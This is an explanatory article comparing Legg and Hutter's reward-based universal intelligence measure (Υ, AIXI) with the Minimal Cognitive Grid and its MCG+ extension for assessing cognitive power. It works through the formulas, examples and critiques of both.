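# Universal intelligence and cognitive power: why a reward-based measure and a multi-dimensional assessment can disagree

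## What is universal intelligence, and how is it calculated from reward?

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how much reward an agent can expect to earn across all the environments that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting more. Another way to assess an agent is to look at what it is made of, which mental faculties it has and how it does on tests. In 2024 Bringsjord, Bello and Oswald, in *The Minimal Cognitive Grid+, Universal Cognition and Perceptual Performance*, claimed that an agent could have maximal universal intelligence even though its "cognitive power", assessed in this second way, was vanishingly small.

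The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter developed the reward-based measure from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. In Solomonoff's theory, an ideal reasoner predicts how a sequence of symbols will continue by keeping every explanation that fits the symbols so far and trusting the simpler explanations more. Around 2000 Hutter extended this theory from predicting to acting, and defined an ideal agent called AIXI. Legg (2008) explains in his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, that the next step was to use the same theory to define intelligence itself. Legg and Hutter (2005) first stated the definition in a two-page paper, *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, and Legg and Hutter (2007) gave the full definition and its justification in *Universal Intelligence*.

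The idea is still in use. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, places "Universal AI" at the far end of a continuum of machine intelligence and calls that endpoint theoretically well understood.

### The Two Coins Game

Legg and Hutter introduce their set-up with a gambling game. In each round, a machine tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether none, one or two will show heads. The player wins both coins if the guess is correct and nothing otherwise.

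The player is the *agent*, which in this theory means anything that chooses an action based on what has happened so far. The coins, the tossing and the paying out make up the *environment*. A guess is an *action*, the sight of the settled coins is an *observation*, and the dollar (or the lack of one) is the *reward*, a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. The record of observations, rewards and actions up to a given moment is the *history*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing its next action from the history, and the rule may include chance. Legg and Hutter call each round of the exchange a cycle.

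With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. An agent that always guesses one head therefore expects 50 cents a round, and no policy does better. If the coins are biased, the best guess may change. It becomes two heads once each coin's chance of landing heads passes two-thirds. If that chance is 0.8, for example, two heads come up in 64 per cent of rounds and one head in only 32 per cent, so an agent that keeps guessing one earns half as much on average as an agent that guesses two. The agent isn't told the bias, so a better agent keeps count of the heads and changes its guess if another looks better based on the count.

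The environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward for any history. The agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each next action. The environment moves first, so a history runs o₁r₁a₁o₂r₂a₂…, where o is an observation, r a reward and a an action. These definitions don't specify how the agent or the environment works internally, so π could be a learning program, a gigantic list of prepared answers, or a person pressing buttons.

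### From the experts' definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter base their case for counting success at games of this sort as intelligence on what psychologists had already written. They collected ten definitions of human intelligence and looked for what these had in common. Alfred Binet, who devised the first modern intelligence test in 1905, wrote about judgement and adapting oneself to circumstances. W. F. Dearborn wrote about the capacity to learn or profit by experience, and David Wechsler about acting purposefully and dealing effectively with the environment.

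In all ten definitions, an individual faces an external environment, problem or situation. References to profit, success and purpose imply that the individual has a goal, though the definitions don't specify what it is. The emphasis on learning and adapting implies that the individual doesn't fully know its environment beforehand, so it must be able to cope with a range of possibilities. Legg and Hutter summarized these ideas in a working definition, which says that intelligence is a measure of how well an agent can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

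Legg and Hutter openly chose ten definitions that take a similar view, so a common core was to be expected. They also considered definitions that fit less well, including a statement signed by 52 experts that describes intelligence as a very general capability involving reasoning, planning, abstract thinking, learning quickly and more. Legg and Hutter did not dispute this list, but they left it out of their definition. They argued that an agent without one of these abilities would do worse in some environments, so its results would already reflect the lack. In their view, intelligence is the *effect* of such capacities, and an agent might produce the same effect with capacities that no human has. Much of the later disagreement about cognitive power stems from this decision, because a method that assesses faculties one by one treats the abilities themselves as what should be measured.

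Legg and Hutter also left efficiency out of their definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), a review of attempts at a general definition, presents theirs alongside Pei Wang's, which defines intelligence as adapting to the environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter thought a requirement of limited resources was either redundant, if limits on computation are a fact of nature, or mistaken. A rat with human problem-solving abilities would not seem *more* intelligent than a human merely because its brain was smaller. Speed of learning still affects an agent's score in their measure, because an agent that needs a thousand cycles to notice a pattern misses reward it could have earned during those cycles.

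### Why reward

The working definition mentions goals, so an agent needs a way to find out what its goal is. A designer could build the goal in, but each agent would then have only one, and the measure is supposed to cover flexible agents. People can tell each other what they want done, but this works with almost no other agents, and Legg and Hutter point out that explaining a task to a dog or a cat does not work.

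Animal trainers and animal psychologists use food to reward the behaviour they want, and the animal learns which behaviour that is. Legg and Hutter used the same method. In their definition, the environment sends the agent a separate signal that indicates how good its present situation is. Every agent then has the same goal in a narrow sense, to collect as much reward as it can. But the environment determines what is rewarded, so in a wider sense the goal can vary without limit, from winning at chess to guessing coin flips. Setting an agent a new task only requires specifying a new environment. This is also the standard arrangement in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, so the definition could draw on existing theory.

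Measuring intelligence by reward has a drawback, which Legg and Hutter mention when discussing animal tests. A low score can mean that the agent could not do the task, or that it never worked out what the task was, and we cannot tell which from the reward signal alone.

It is also odd to treat reward as part of the environment, because the world does not generally issue rewards. A burn hurts because of how a nervous system interprets it. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a more accurate model would have a third component, a goal system that observes the environment and issues the reward, but they folded it into the environment for convenience. They could not make it part of the agent, because a perfect agent would then simply give itself the maximum reward forever. Later theory depends less on reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) generalises AIXI to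 agents that pursue a utility function over whole histories, whose environments need to produce only observations. The formula for the original measure is still built on reward.

### Adding up reward in one environment

The first part of the formula is a number for how well agent π does in a single environment μ. Simply adding up the rewards is inadequate because an interaction may go on forever, and because it matters when the rewards arrive. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly learns to get 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2, then gets 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the first leads by 90 to 36. The second draws level at cycle 640 and leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000 cycles, so which agent is better depends on how long one is prepared to wait.

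Reinforcement learning usually weighs immediate rewards against later ones with a discount factor, a number below 1 that multiplies a reward's value once for each cycle of delay. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten cycles ahead is worth about 0.42 now, and the agent in effect plans about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter objected that any such horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but far too little for chess. They also wanted a single measure of intelligence, and each choice of discount factor would give a different one.

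So they put the restriction on the environments. An environment is admissible only if the total reward it gives out, over the whole infinite run, can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then just the expected sum:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1

The E is the average over all chance outcomes, in the environment or in the agent. The Two Coins Game as described above does not qualify, because a player who wins a dollar every other round wins an unlimited amount. It would qualify if the prizes shrank, for example to 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third, and so on. The prizes would then add up to 1, and with fair coins a player who always guesses one would have a value of 1/2.

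In some environments early reward is worth more than late reward, while in others late reward may be worth more. Legg notes in his thesis that because the measure includes every admissible environment, it also includes every possible preference between earlier and later reward.

### Which environments to include

"A wide range" suggests including as many environments as possible, but Legg and Hutter included only those whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Without that limit there would be uncountably many environments, and most would have no finite description, so nobody could specify them or run them on a computer. Most would also have no structure for an agent to learn.

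A computable environment can be random, because the definition requires only that a program can compute the probability of each outcome. No program can predict the tosses of a fair coin, but a very short one can give each side a probability of one half. The set of computable environments, which Legg and Hutter call E, includes environments of any degree of complexity. They also observe that no known law of physics falls outside it.

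### Weighting by simplicity

The set of environments, E, is infinite, so one cannot take a plain average over it. Some environments have to count for more than others. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence.

Intelligence tests already depend on a preference for simpler rules. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, and it gives 58 for k = 5. The person who sets the test marks 58 wrong because the rule behind 10 is simpler.

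In a second example, a less intelligent player does better by luck. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note. By the thirteenth note, any sensible player is saying yes every time, but the player doesn't know that saying yes to the thirteenth will get him shot. A player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no at that point and live. Legg and Hutter did not want their measure to favour that player on average. An environment with an arbitrary trap at step thirteen takes longer to describe than the same environment without it. If simpler environments are given more weight, a player who trusts simple patterns scores higher overall, even though he dies in this one.

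They defined "simple" precisely using *Kolmogorov complexity*, K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop prints it. A long string of random digits has high complexity because usually no program for it is much shorter than the string. An environment μ is a rule for calculating probabilities, and its complexity K(μ) is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies the rule.

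Program length depends on the programming language, so the theory specifies a *reference machine*, a particular universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any program), on which all lengths are measured. Changing the machine changes the lengths by a limited amount. If a 20-bit translator program lets the new machine run the old one's programs, the shortest program for any string grows by at most 20 bits. That difference is negligible for strings with complexities in the millions of bits, but it may matter for the short programs that dominate the measure. Legg and Hutter conceded that a different reference machine can change how agents rank relative to each other.

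The last step turns lengths into weights. An environment of complexity K gets the weight 2^−K, so each additional bit halves the weight. The weight is 1/1,024 at 10 bits and about one in a million at 20 bits. On the reference machine, no valid program is the beginning of another, so the weights add up to at most 1.

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) welcome the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments, but they reject using Occam's razor to give simpler environments more weight. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler environments are more likely to be real. They grant that machine learning has arguments for simplicity, but those arguments concern ease of computation and how well a prediction carries over to new data.

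The objection counts against the step from "a good reasoner prefers simple hypotheses" to "simple environments deserve more weight", but it counts less against unequal weights in general. Any set of weights with a finite total must shrink towards zero along an infinite list. Since only finitely many environments lie below any given complexity, very complex ones get little weight under any such scheme. Legg and Hutter chose how fast the weights shrink, halving them for each additional bit of complexity, and the language used to count the bits.

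### Complexity, and why not difficulty

The weight that Legg and Hutter give an environment depends on its complexity, which can be very different from how hard it is to do well there. Hard problems therefore don't necessarily get the most weight.

They ask the reader to imagine an environment where actions and observations are related so intricately that an agent could hardly predict what it will observe next, but the reward is always the maximum whatever the agent does. This environment is extremely complex but not difficult, since an agent that does nothing performs perfectly. They call a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex, and here the simplest good solution is as short as a solution can be. The reverse is also possible, as in a board game with simple rules that takes a very complex strategy to play well.

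They base the weights on the complexity of worlds because Occam's razor is about explanations. An agent uses it to decide which world it is probably in, and how easy that world would be to exploit is irrelevant to that decision. A measure that rewards agents for using the razor properly must therefore weight worlds by their complexity.

There is also a practical reason to weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty. The environment that always gives the maximum reward has endless variations that differ only in irrelevant details. They are all equally easy, so a weight based only on difficulty would be the same for each, and their total would be infinite. Weighting by complexity gives the more elaborate variations less and less weight. These variations also don't affect the comparison between agents, because every agent earns the same reward in them. Legg was less strict in his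 thesis, where he allowed that weighting by the simplest good solution "may have some merit" and mentioned prediction methods in which something similar works well.

### The formula, and one worked term

The universal intelligence of an agent, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is its value in each environment, multiplied by the weight of that environment and summed over all of them:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ), over every environment μ in E

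Legg gives an equivalent interpretation of Υ as the total reward an agent should expect in a randomly chosen environment, apart from a constant that makes the weights add up to 1. Simple environments are far more likely to be chosen, and the agent is not told which one it is in.

The total reward is easy to calculate in one of Legg and Hutter's environments. The agent has two actions, up and down, and nothing to observe. In cycle k, the reward is 2^−k if the agent's last two actions differ and 0 if they are the same. The agent must act twice before its actions can be compared, so the first possible reward is 1/8, in cycle 3. The later possible rewards are 1/16, 1/32 and so on, so the total is at most 1/4.

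An agent that strictly alternates between up and down collects all the available reward. One that picks at random changes its action half the time, so it expects half the total, and one that always does the same thing gets nothing. How much each value contributes to Υ depends on the environment's complexity, K. Nobody can give the true figure, which also depends on the reference machine, but if K were 10, each value would be multiplied by 2^−10.

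| Agent | Expected total reward V | Contribution to Υ if K = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alternates between up and down | 1/4 | 2^−12, about 0.00024 |
| Chooses at random | 1/8 | 2^−13, about 0.00012 |
| Always repeats one action | 0 | 0 |

(In his thesis Legg numbers the cycles so that the first reward can come in cycle 2. That doubles the first two rows and changes nothing in the comparison.)

These amounts are tiny, and each is only one term in an infinite sum. An environment that rewards repetition presumably has about the same complexity, and there the constant agent would narrow the gap, because an agent that can only alternate would get nothing. To do well in both environments, an agent has to find out which one it is in, so the formula favours learning even though it contains only reward and program length.

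### How the measure ranks some agents

Legg and Hutter applied the definition to several invented agents and one real machine. They could not calculate any of the scores, so they ranked the agents by informal argument.

An agent that acts at random scores lowest, apart from agents that try to fail. Its score is above zero because some environments reward every agent, but it exploits no patterns, even obvious ones. Deep Blue, IBM's top-level chess computer, also scores very low because it does well in one environment and poorly elsewhere, and chess is not a simple environment. Even if a program of only 100 bits could specify chess, perfect play would add no more than 2^−100 to the score, which is less than 10^−30 of the available scale. The alternating agent gains far more just by alternating.

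By Legg's own account, an agent that can only learn to predict the sequences 0000… and 1111… would outrank Deep Blue, which he admitted is counterintuitive. He argued in defence that such cases arise only with artificial constructions, because any human who can play chess can also continue a row of zeros. That is true of humans, but it does not help with machines, which are what the measure is for. The example also shows how heavily Υ weights the simplest problems.

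Legg and Hutter rank a simple learning agent above both the random agent and Deep Blue because it finds some regularity to use in a great many environments. The agent keeps a table of the rewards that followed each action under each observation. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record for its current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It fails in the alternating environment because it cannot relate an action to the previous one. A version whose table covers the last two cycles can do this, so it ranks higher.

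That version also fails in an environment modelled on a playground slide. At the bottom, an agent can rest for a reward of 2^−(k+4) in cycle k, or climb for no reward. From the top, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and sliding in cycle k gives a reward of 2^−k. Over any two cycles, climbing and then sliding gives a little over five times the reward of resting twice. An agent that looks only at the next reward rests except when a random move sends it up the ladder. One that adds up the next two expected rewards climbs, and Legg and Hutter rank it above all the others so far.

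The ordering is plausible, but it holds only "in general", and exceptions are not hard to find. In the alternating environment, a table-learner that came to favour one action throughout would change actions in only 9.5 per cent of cycles. Its expected total would be about 0.024, against 0.125 for the random agent that it is supposed to beat. The ranking holds only if the simple environments in which the learner does better outweigh those in which it does worse. Legg and Hutter found this obvious and did not prove it. They acknowledged that it is usually hard to establish which of two more complex agents has the higher score.

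Legg and Hutter were unsure how high humans would score. A human would spot the pattern in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for input from the human senses, so they thought it possible that humans do not score much higher than some learning algorithms.

### AIXI, the upper bound

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, starts by giving every environment its weight 2^−K. As observations and rewards come in, it shifts its confidence towards the environments that made them likely and drops those they contradict. Before each action, it considers every possible future course of the interaction and its probability, then takes the action with the greatest expected future reward. This is the best possible strategy for the draw by lot described above, so no agent can have a higher Υ. Legg notes that Hutter originally defined AIXI with discounted rewards, so it has to be redefined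 for environments with bounded total reward before it maximises Υ exactly.

A "maximally intelligent" agent achieves the highest possible weighted total across environments, which doesn't require a perfect score in each one. For example, one environment might give a reward of 1 if the agent's first action is up, and another might give the same reward if it is down. No agent can collect the full reward in both, because it can't tell them apart before it acts. In any particular environment, a much cruder agent may therefore do better by luck. However, Legg reports that Hutter proved no agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one.

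Researchers had also hoped that AIXI, given enough time, would come to act optimally in every computable environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recounts that this conjecture failed because AIXI may never reach optimal behaviour if its initial weights are badly chosen, although deliberate exploration can fix this. An AIXI with badly chosen weights would still have the highest possible Υ when Υ is calculated with those same weights.

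### A definition and not a test

Nobody can calculate Υ, because it depends on K, which cannot be computed in general. To prove that a program is the shortest for its job, one would have to know what all the shorter programs do. Some of those never finish, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow. A search can improve the estimate of K by finding shorter programs, but it cannot in general prove that it has found the shortest, so the worked example had to assume its value of 10. AIXI has the same problem. Legg and Hutter add that even if K were known, calculating all those possible futures would be hopeless in practice.

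Because universal intelligence can't be computed, Legg and Hutter insisted that it was a definition of intelligence and not a practical test. They defended this distinction by analogy with randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, which means that no program can compress it. No one can check a sequence for every regularity, so statisticians run a finite set of tests. If those tests were the definition, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all, and it would count as random. Legg and Hutter therefore thought that the right response to an uncomputable definition was to look for better tests and leave the definition unchanged.

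They did sketch a possible test. An examiner could generate programs at random, run the agent in the environment each one describes, and weight the scores by program length. Or the examiner could work through the programs from the shortest upwards, since the short ones contribute most, and wipe the agent's memory between environments so that it could not learn the order of the list. Either method would need a computable substitute for K, such as a measure that counts a program's running time as well as its length. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the task four years later in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They began by acknowledging that building a practical test from a measure that is computable only in the limit "is not straightforward".

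## How is cognitive power assessed on several dimensions?

Bringsjord and colleagues calculate an agent's cognitive power, written Π, with a method called MCG+. It builds on the Minimal Cognitive Grid (MCG), which the computer scientist Antonio Lieto introduced in his 2021 book *Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds*. The grid rates an artificial system on how much its parts work like those of a natural mind, how many mental faculties it covers, and how closely its performance matches that of people or animals. Two agents that always choose the same actions collect the same rewards, so they have the same universal intelligence. Their grid ratings can still differ, because their parts may work differently.

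### The purpose of the grid

*Analyzing the Explanatory Power of Bionic Systems With the Minimal Cognitive Grid* (Lieto, 2022) describes the usual method of computational cognitive science, a field whose researchers build programs to find out how natural minds work. A researcher starts with a hypothesis about the mechanism behind some behaviour in a person or an animal. She builds an artificial system that contains this mechanism, puts it in the same conditions and compares its behaviour with that of the person or animal. If the two are similar, the hypothesis gains support, and if they differ, she may have to reject it.

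This comparison is informative only if the artificial system uses the mechanism in question. An aeroplane flies, but its engines and fixed wings don't explain how a bird flies. Lieto wanted a practical way to tell how much an artificial system could explain about a natural one, so *The Minimal Cognitive Grid* (Lieto, 2022) presents the grid as a way to compare and rank the "explanatory status" of artificial systems.

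Lieto started with a list of seven dimensions that the roboticist Barbara Webb drew up in 2001 for robots modelled on animals. He objected that her list left out programs without bodies and higher-level facts about human thinking, such as the shortcuts people use in reasoning. He also thought two of her dimensions, biological relevance and structural accuracy, largely overlapped. He merged them, kept generality and performance match, and dropped the rest.

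### Functional and structural components

A functional component reproduces what some part of a natural mind or brain does, while a structural component also models the internal mechanism behind it.

Lieto's example of a functional component comes from an experiment on lampreys, eel-like fish that stay upright by moving the tail and other parts of the body when something tips them. Zelenin and colleagues replaced a nerve pathway involved in this reflex with an electromechanical device. The device detected the activity of certain neurons and produced corrective movements, using the rule the researchers thought the pathway followed. The fish could still stabilise itself, which supported the researchers' hypothesis about which signals lead to which movements. But nobody could learn from the device's internal workings how the neurons turn those signals into movements.

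The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program from the 1980s that finds analogies, is a good example of structural design. The psychologist Dedre Gentner had proposed that people understand an analogy by matching the relations within one subject to the relations within another. In her theory, they match each item to at most one counterpart and prefer large connected systems of relations to isolated resemblances. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) explains how the program carries out these steps. Given descriptions of the solar system and the atom, the program produced three possible matchings and ranked highest the one that paired the sun with the nucleus and a planet with an electron. The program gets its answer roughly as a person would if Gentner is right about people, but the same code is merely functional if she is wrong.

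Most systems lie between the two extremes. A completely structural model of a mind would have to reproduce it down to its physics, so it would be a second mind, no easier to understand than the first. Donvito and Lieto illustrate this with Rosenblueth and Wiener's remark that the best model of a cat is another cat, ideally the same one.

### The three dimensions

The *functional/structural ratio* compares the number of functional components in a system with the number of structural ones. A lower ratio is better. To calculate it, a researcher has to classify each component as functional or structural. Lieto says that the ratio depends on the focus and goal of the model. For instance, a researcher who studies memory may reasonably use a functional component for vision, because how that component works is irrelevant to her question.

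*Generality* is the range of tasks and mental functions that a system can cover. A researcher can assess it by counting those functions or by making a qualitative judgement.

*Performance match* is the similarity between the artificial system's results and those of the natural one. Lieto adds to Webb's version that the system should make the same kinds of error as the person or animal it models and take a similar time over each task. Speed depends partly on the hardware, so he would compare times with the hardware held equal. He also warns that a system could satisfy all these requirements and still work quite differently inside, so he wants to consider the three dimensions together.

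Donvito and Lieto turned these ratings into numbers in order to compare several programs that handle analogies and metaphors. They listed six mechanisms from two psychological theories and gave each a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. A system's structural score, S, is the total weight of the mechanisms it implements. Whatever remains counts as functional, so the ratio is:

(1 − S) / (S + 0.01)

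The 0.01 prevents division by zero. The Structure-Mapping Engine implements the four mechanisms from Gentner's theory and neither of the two from a rival theory of metaphor, so its S is 0.6 and its ratio is about two-thirds. A system with none of the six mechanisms has a ratio of 100. Donvito and Lieto convert the ratio to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The engine scores 0.61 on this scale, and the system with none of the mechanisms scores 0.01.

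For generality, they score a system in four cognitive domains and one sensory and motor domain. The sensory and motor domain counts for half, so a program without a body can get at most 0.5. (They also report a version in which all five domains count equally, and there the limit is 0.8.)

Their accuracy score starts from the difference Δ between the system's proportion of correct answers and the human proportion. The score is 1 / (1 + |Δ|), where the vertical bars mean that the direction of the difference is ignored. They apply it to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which one completes patterns of shapes. In the best-performing age group, the median person got 44 of the 60 problems right. The formula then gives these scores:

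| Correct answers out of 60 | Accuracy score |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.58 |
| 28 | 0.79 |
| 44 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 0.79 |

A perfect test earns no more than one with fewer than half the answers right. Donvito and Lieto score time similarly. An agent that answers instantly gets half marks, and so does one that takes twice as long as a person. They had no timing data for the programs they compared, so they did not use this part of the formula. These rules are sensible for a model of human thinking. If a problem is hard for people but not for the model, the model has probably left out whatever makes it hard for people.

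### From the grid to a single number

Bringsjord and colleagues describe MCG+ as an augmented and formalised version of the grid. They published it in an extended abstract for a 2024 conference of the Italian Association for Cognitive Science. The abstract includes one small table, which they call a simplified, partial view of the method.

The assessor first chooses a level of description, L, for the agent. Each component visible at that level gets its own functional/structural ratio, whereas in Lieto's grid the ratio describes the whole system.

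The simplified table measures generality by the number of cognitive faculties the agent has. Bringsjord and colleagues consider this inadequate, because the mere presence of a faculty is not very informative. The full method therefore represents the faculties as nodes in a hypergraph, a network in which one link can join more than two nodes. A one-way link means that data flow from one faculty to another, and a two-way link means that the two can work together. Suppose that two agents both have perception, memory and reasoning. In the first agent, perception supplies data to the other two, which also exchange information, while in the second each faculty works alone. A simple count gives both agents 3, although only the first has any links. The full method calculates generality from quantities such as the number of nodes and the number of links.

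For performance, the table gives the agent's total score on a series of tests. Bringsjord and colleagues give an example from the Spatial Test Battery, which Johns Hopkins University developed for people. The agent studies a picture of assorted objects for a minute and then answers questions from memory, such as whether there was a zebra to the right of a bird.

A final function, which the abstract does not specify, combines all these results into one natural number, Π. Bringsjord and colleagues report that MCG+ agrees with Lieto's verdicts on the systems he had analysed, including IBM's question-answering system Watson and the Go program AlphaGo. He had found serious deficiencies in both. Bringsjord and colleagues don't give the Π values, however, and nobody could recalculate them without the function.

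The claim that Π can be vanishingly small in a maximally intelligent agent depends heavily on the choice of function. If the function multiplies the three dimensions, a score near zero on one brings the total near zero, whatever the other scores are. If it adds them, a high score on one dimension can make up for a low score on another. Donvito and Lieto chose addition for the original grid, with a weight of one half on structure and one quarter each on generality and performance match. Under this rule, an agent with no structural components but full marks on everything else would score about 0.505 out of 1. Multiplying the same three numbers would give it 0.01. The weights can also matter. In Donvito and Lieto's own comparison, equal weights combined with the alternative generality score moved large language models above a program based on a theory of metaphor.

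It is also unclear what "vanishingly small" means for a natural number. Natural numbers have no values between 0 and 1, so Π can only be small compared with the numbers other agents get, and the abstract gives no upper limit or typical value.

A problem arises earlier for an agent with no structural components, because computing its ratio requires dividing by zero. Lieto had already marked the ratio "not applicable" in this case, for the lamprey device. Donvito and Lieto instead add 0.01, but the choice of constant is a convention, and a smaller one would give a larger ratio. The published account of MCG+ does not mention the case. Entirely functional agents are presumably the kind that should have little cognitive power, so the omission affects the examples that matter most.

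The level of description could also change the result. A program might have separate modules for working memory and planning, connected much as a psychologist would connect them in a diagram of the mind. At the level of modules, the program looks structural. One level down, the memory module may be an ordinary database that never forgets anything, and the program no longer resembles a mind. MCG+ needs a rule for choosing between these levels, or a reason why the choice doesn't matter.

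The abstract also does not specify which tests to include or how to put their scores on a common scale. If one test has 60 marks and another has 5, a plain sum mostly reflects the first. Adding tests raises the total of any agent that scores above zero on them.

### Psychometric AI and the made-to-measure machine

The performance dimension comes from Psychometric AI, which Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) proposed in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* as an answer to that question. Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that measures mental abilities, usually with tests. In their first version, an agent counts as intelligent if and only if it does very well on every established, validated intelligence test. Because ordinary IQ tests are rather narrow, they added tests of other mental abilities, including artistic and literary creativity and mechanical ability. The aim of AI would then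 be to build systems that do at least solidly on all of these tests.

*Psychometric Artificial Intelligence* (Bringsjord, 2011) traces the approach to a 1973 paper by Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI. Newell complained that psychologists studied one small piece of thinking after another and never put the pieces together. One remedy he suggested was to build a single program that could take a whole standard intelligence test, such as the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Its tasks range from arranging pictures into a story to answering general questions, such as why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic. The program would also have to take in the instructions for each task.

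Bringsjord and Schimanski's example was a robot called PERI, which had a camera, a mechanical arm and a program for reasoning. It could solve block puzzles like those in the Wechsler test. In one commercial puzzle, the player must arrange four cubes so that all touching edges have the same colour. PERI solved the puzzle's hardest configuration in seconds, while a clever person could need up to half an hour.

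Legg and Hutter doubted that tests of this kind could measure the intelligence of machines. An IQ test works on people partly because of what we already know about people. Someone who is good at completing patterns of shapes uses a brain that also does many other things, so we can infer much more from the result than skill with shapes. But a programmer can write separate routines for shape patterns, number sequences and verbal analogies, and combine them in one machine. Legg and Hutter point out that such a machine might get a respectable IQ score and be "next to useless" at anything else. In their view, adding more tests doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide what to test.

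Bringsjord and Schimanski had expected the opposite. They were fairly confident that an agent able to pass the established tests would, as a side effect, be capable of many other advanced feats. That generalisation is well supported for people, but whether it holds for a machine depends on how the machine was designed, and a designer who knows the tests in advance can take the shortcut that Legg and Hutter describe. Newell's requirement makes this harder, since a bundle of fixed routines can't follow instructions for a task its designer did not foresee. But the requirement helps only if the examiner withholds some tasks, and with a fixed list of published tests, the designer knows what to prepare for.

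MCG+ offers some protection, which test scores alone lack, against overrating a system of unconnected routines. Such a system would have few or no links in the hypergraph, so it should get a lower generality score than an agent whose faculties work together. The size of the difference again depends on the missing arithmetic.

### Is Π a measure of power or of likeness?

Lieto made the grid to rank artificial systems by how well they explain natural minds. Bringsjord and colleagues use the extended grid to measure how much cognitive power an agent has, which isn't obviously the same thing.

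There is a reasonable case for their reading. Any set of tests is finite, so an agent can score highly by using tricks that fail on the next task, and looking inside the agent may reveal them. Legg and Hutter themselves quote the researcher R. R. Gudwin, who thought that a "black box" test of behaviour was insufficient and wanted to examine a system's structures and algorithms as well. The human mind is also the best-known mechanism for handling a very wide range of problems, and a system organised in the same way might share some of that range. Lieto suggests something similar when he writes that structural models can help with tasks that are easy for people but very hard for machines built in other ways.

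MCG+ has also moved somewhat away from measuring likeness to humans. Lieto's third dimension is performance *match*, so a perfect score on Raven's test loses marks because people don't get perfect scores. The table for MCG+ calls this dimension "Performance" and enters a sum of test scores. If those scores are ordinary marks, an agent gains by outperforming people. Since generality is measured by faculties and their connections, two of the three dimensions could then be read as measures of ability.

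The functional/structural ratio is much harder to defend as a measure of power. An agent might do arithmetic as people do, carrying digits and sometimes losing track of them. If an engineer replaces this component with a calculator chip, the agent can do everything it could do before, faster and without mistakes, but it has one fewer structural component, so its ratio gets worse. Unless the gain in test scores outweighs this loss, the improvement lowers the agent's "power". The ratio also depends on the purpose of the model and on which theory of the human mind is correct. It would be strange for a measure of an agent's power to change because psychologists revised a theory of memory, when the agent itself had not changed.

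People who work with the original grid do not treat it as a measure of power, so in their view a very capable system can score low on it. Lieto accepts that Watson and AlphaGo perform at a superhuman level in their own fields, and denies only that they explain how people answer questions or play Go. Lucas Bechberger, reviewing *Cognitive Design for Artificial Minds* in 2021, describes the grid as an assessment of cognitive plausibility. Donvito and Lieto write that a model may generalise broadly and fit human behaviour closely but still be a weak explanation.

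Psychometric AI does not supply the missing link either. Bringsjord and Schimanski said they had not designed PERI to simulate human thinking, and its speed with the cubes would count against it under performance match. As part of the same approach, Bringsjord also introduced a paper in which Cassimatis and Bignoli argued that AI should give up the "model-fit imperative", the demand that a program's behaviour fit human data. Legg and Hutter recount a similar complaint about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in typed conversation. Critics called it a test of humanness because a machine does better if it fakes typing errors and pretends to be slow at arithmetic.

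The argument from hidden tricks shows that an agent's internal mechanism can be evidence of what it would do on other tasks. But a researcher can look for tricks without asking whether the mechanism is human. A general method of search or learning may work on new tasks even if no brain works that way, and a faithful model of one human faculty may fail on all of them. Even where structural likeness is evidence of power, it is not power itself, yet Π counts it as part of the total even when extensive testing has already shown what the agent can do.

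Π is therefore best understood as a mixture of likeness to natural minds, in the first dimension, and something closer to ability, in the other two. An agent could have a very small Π because it has few faculties and fails most tests, or because it is highly capable but works in an unfamiliar way. In the second case, its universal intelligence could well be high.

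## Can an agent score near the maximum on one measure and near zero on the other?

An agent can do this, at least in principle. A finite table of prepared answers can come as close as one likes to the highest possible Υ, although none of its parts work like those of a mind. Whether its Π is close to zero depends on how it does on the chosen tests and how MCG+ combines its three dimensions.

Bringsjord and colleagues write that it is "entirely possible" for an agent's Π to be "vanishingly small" while Υ "declares the agent maximally intelligent". They call this divergence profound and say it needs investigation, but they don't describe such an agent or prove that one exists. They expect one because Υ leaves out everything MCG+ records about an agent's components and faculties.

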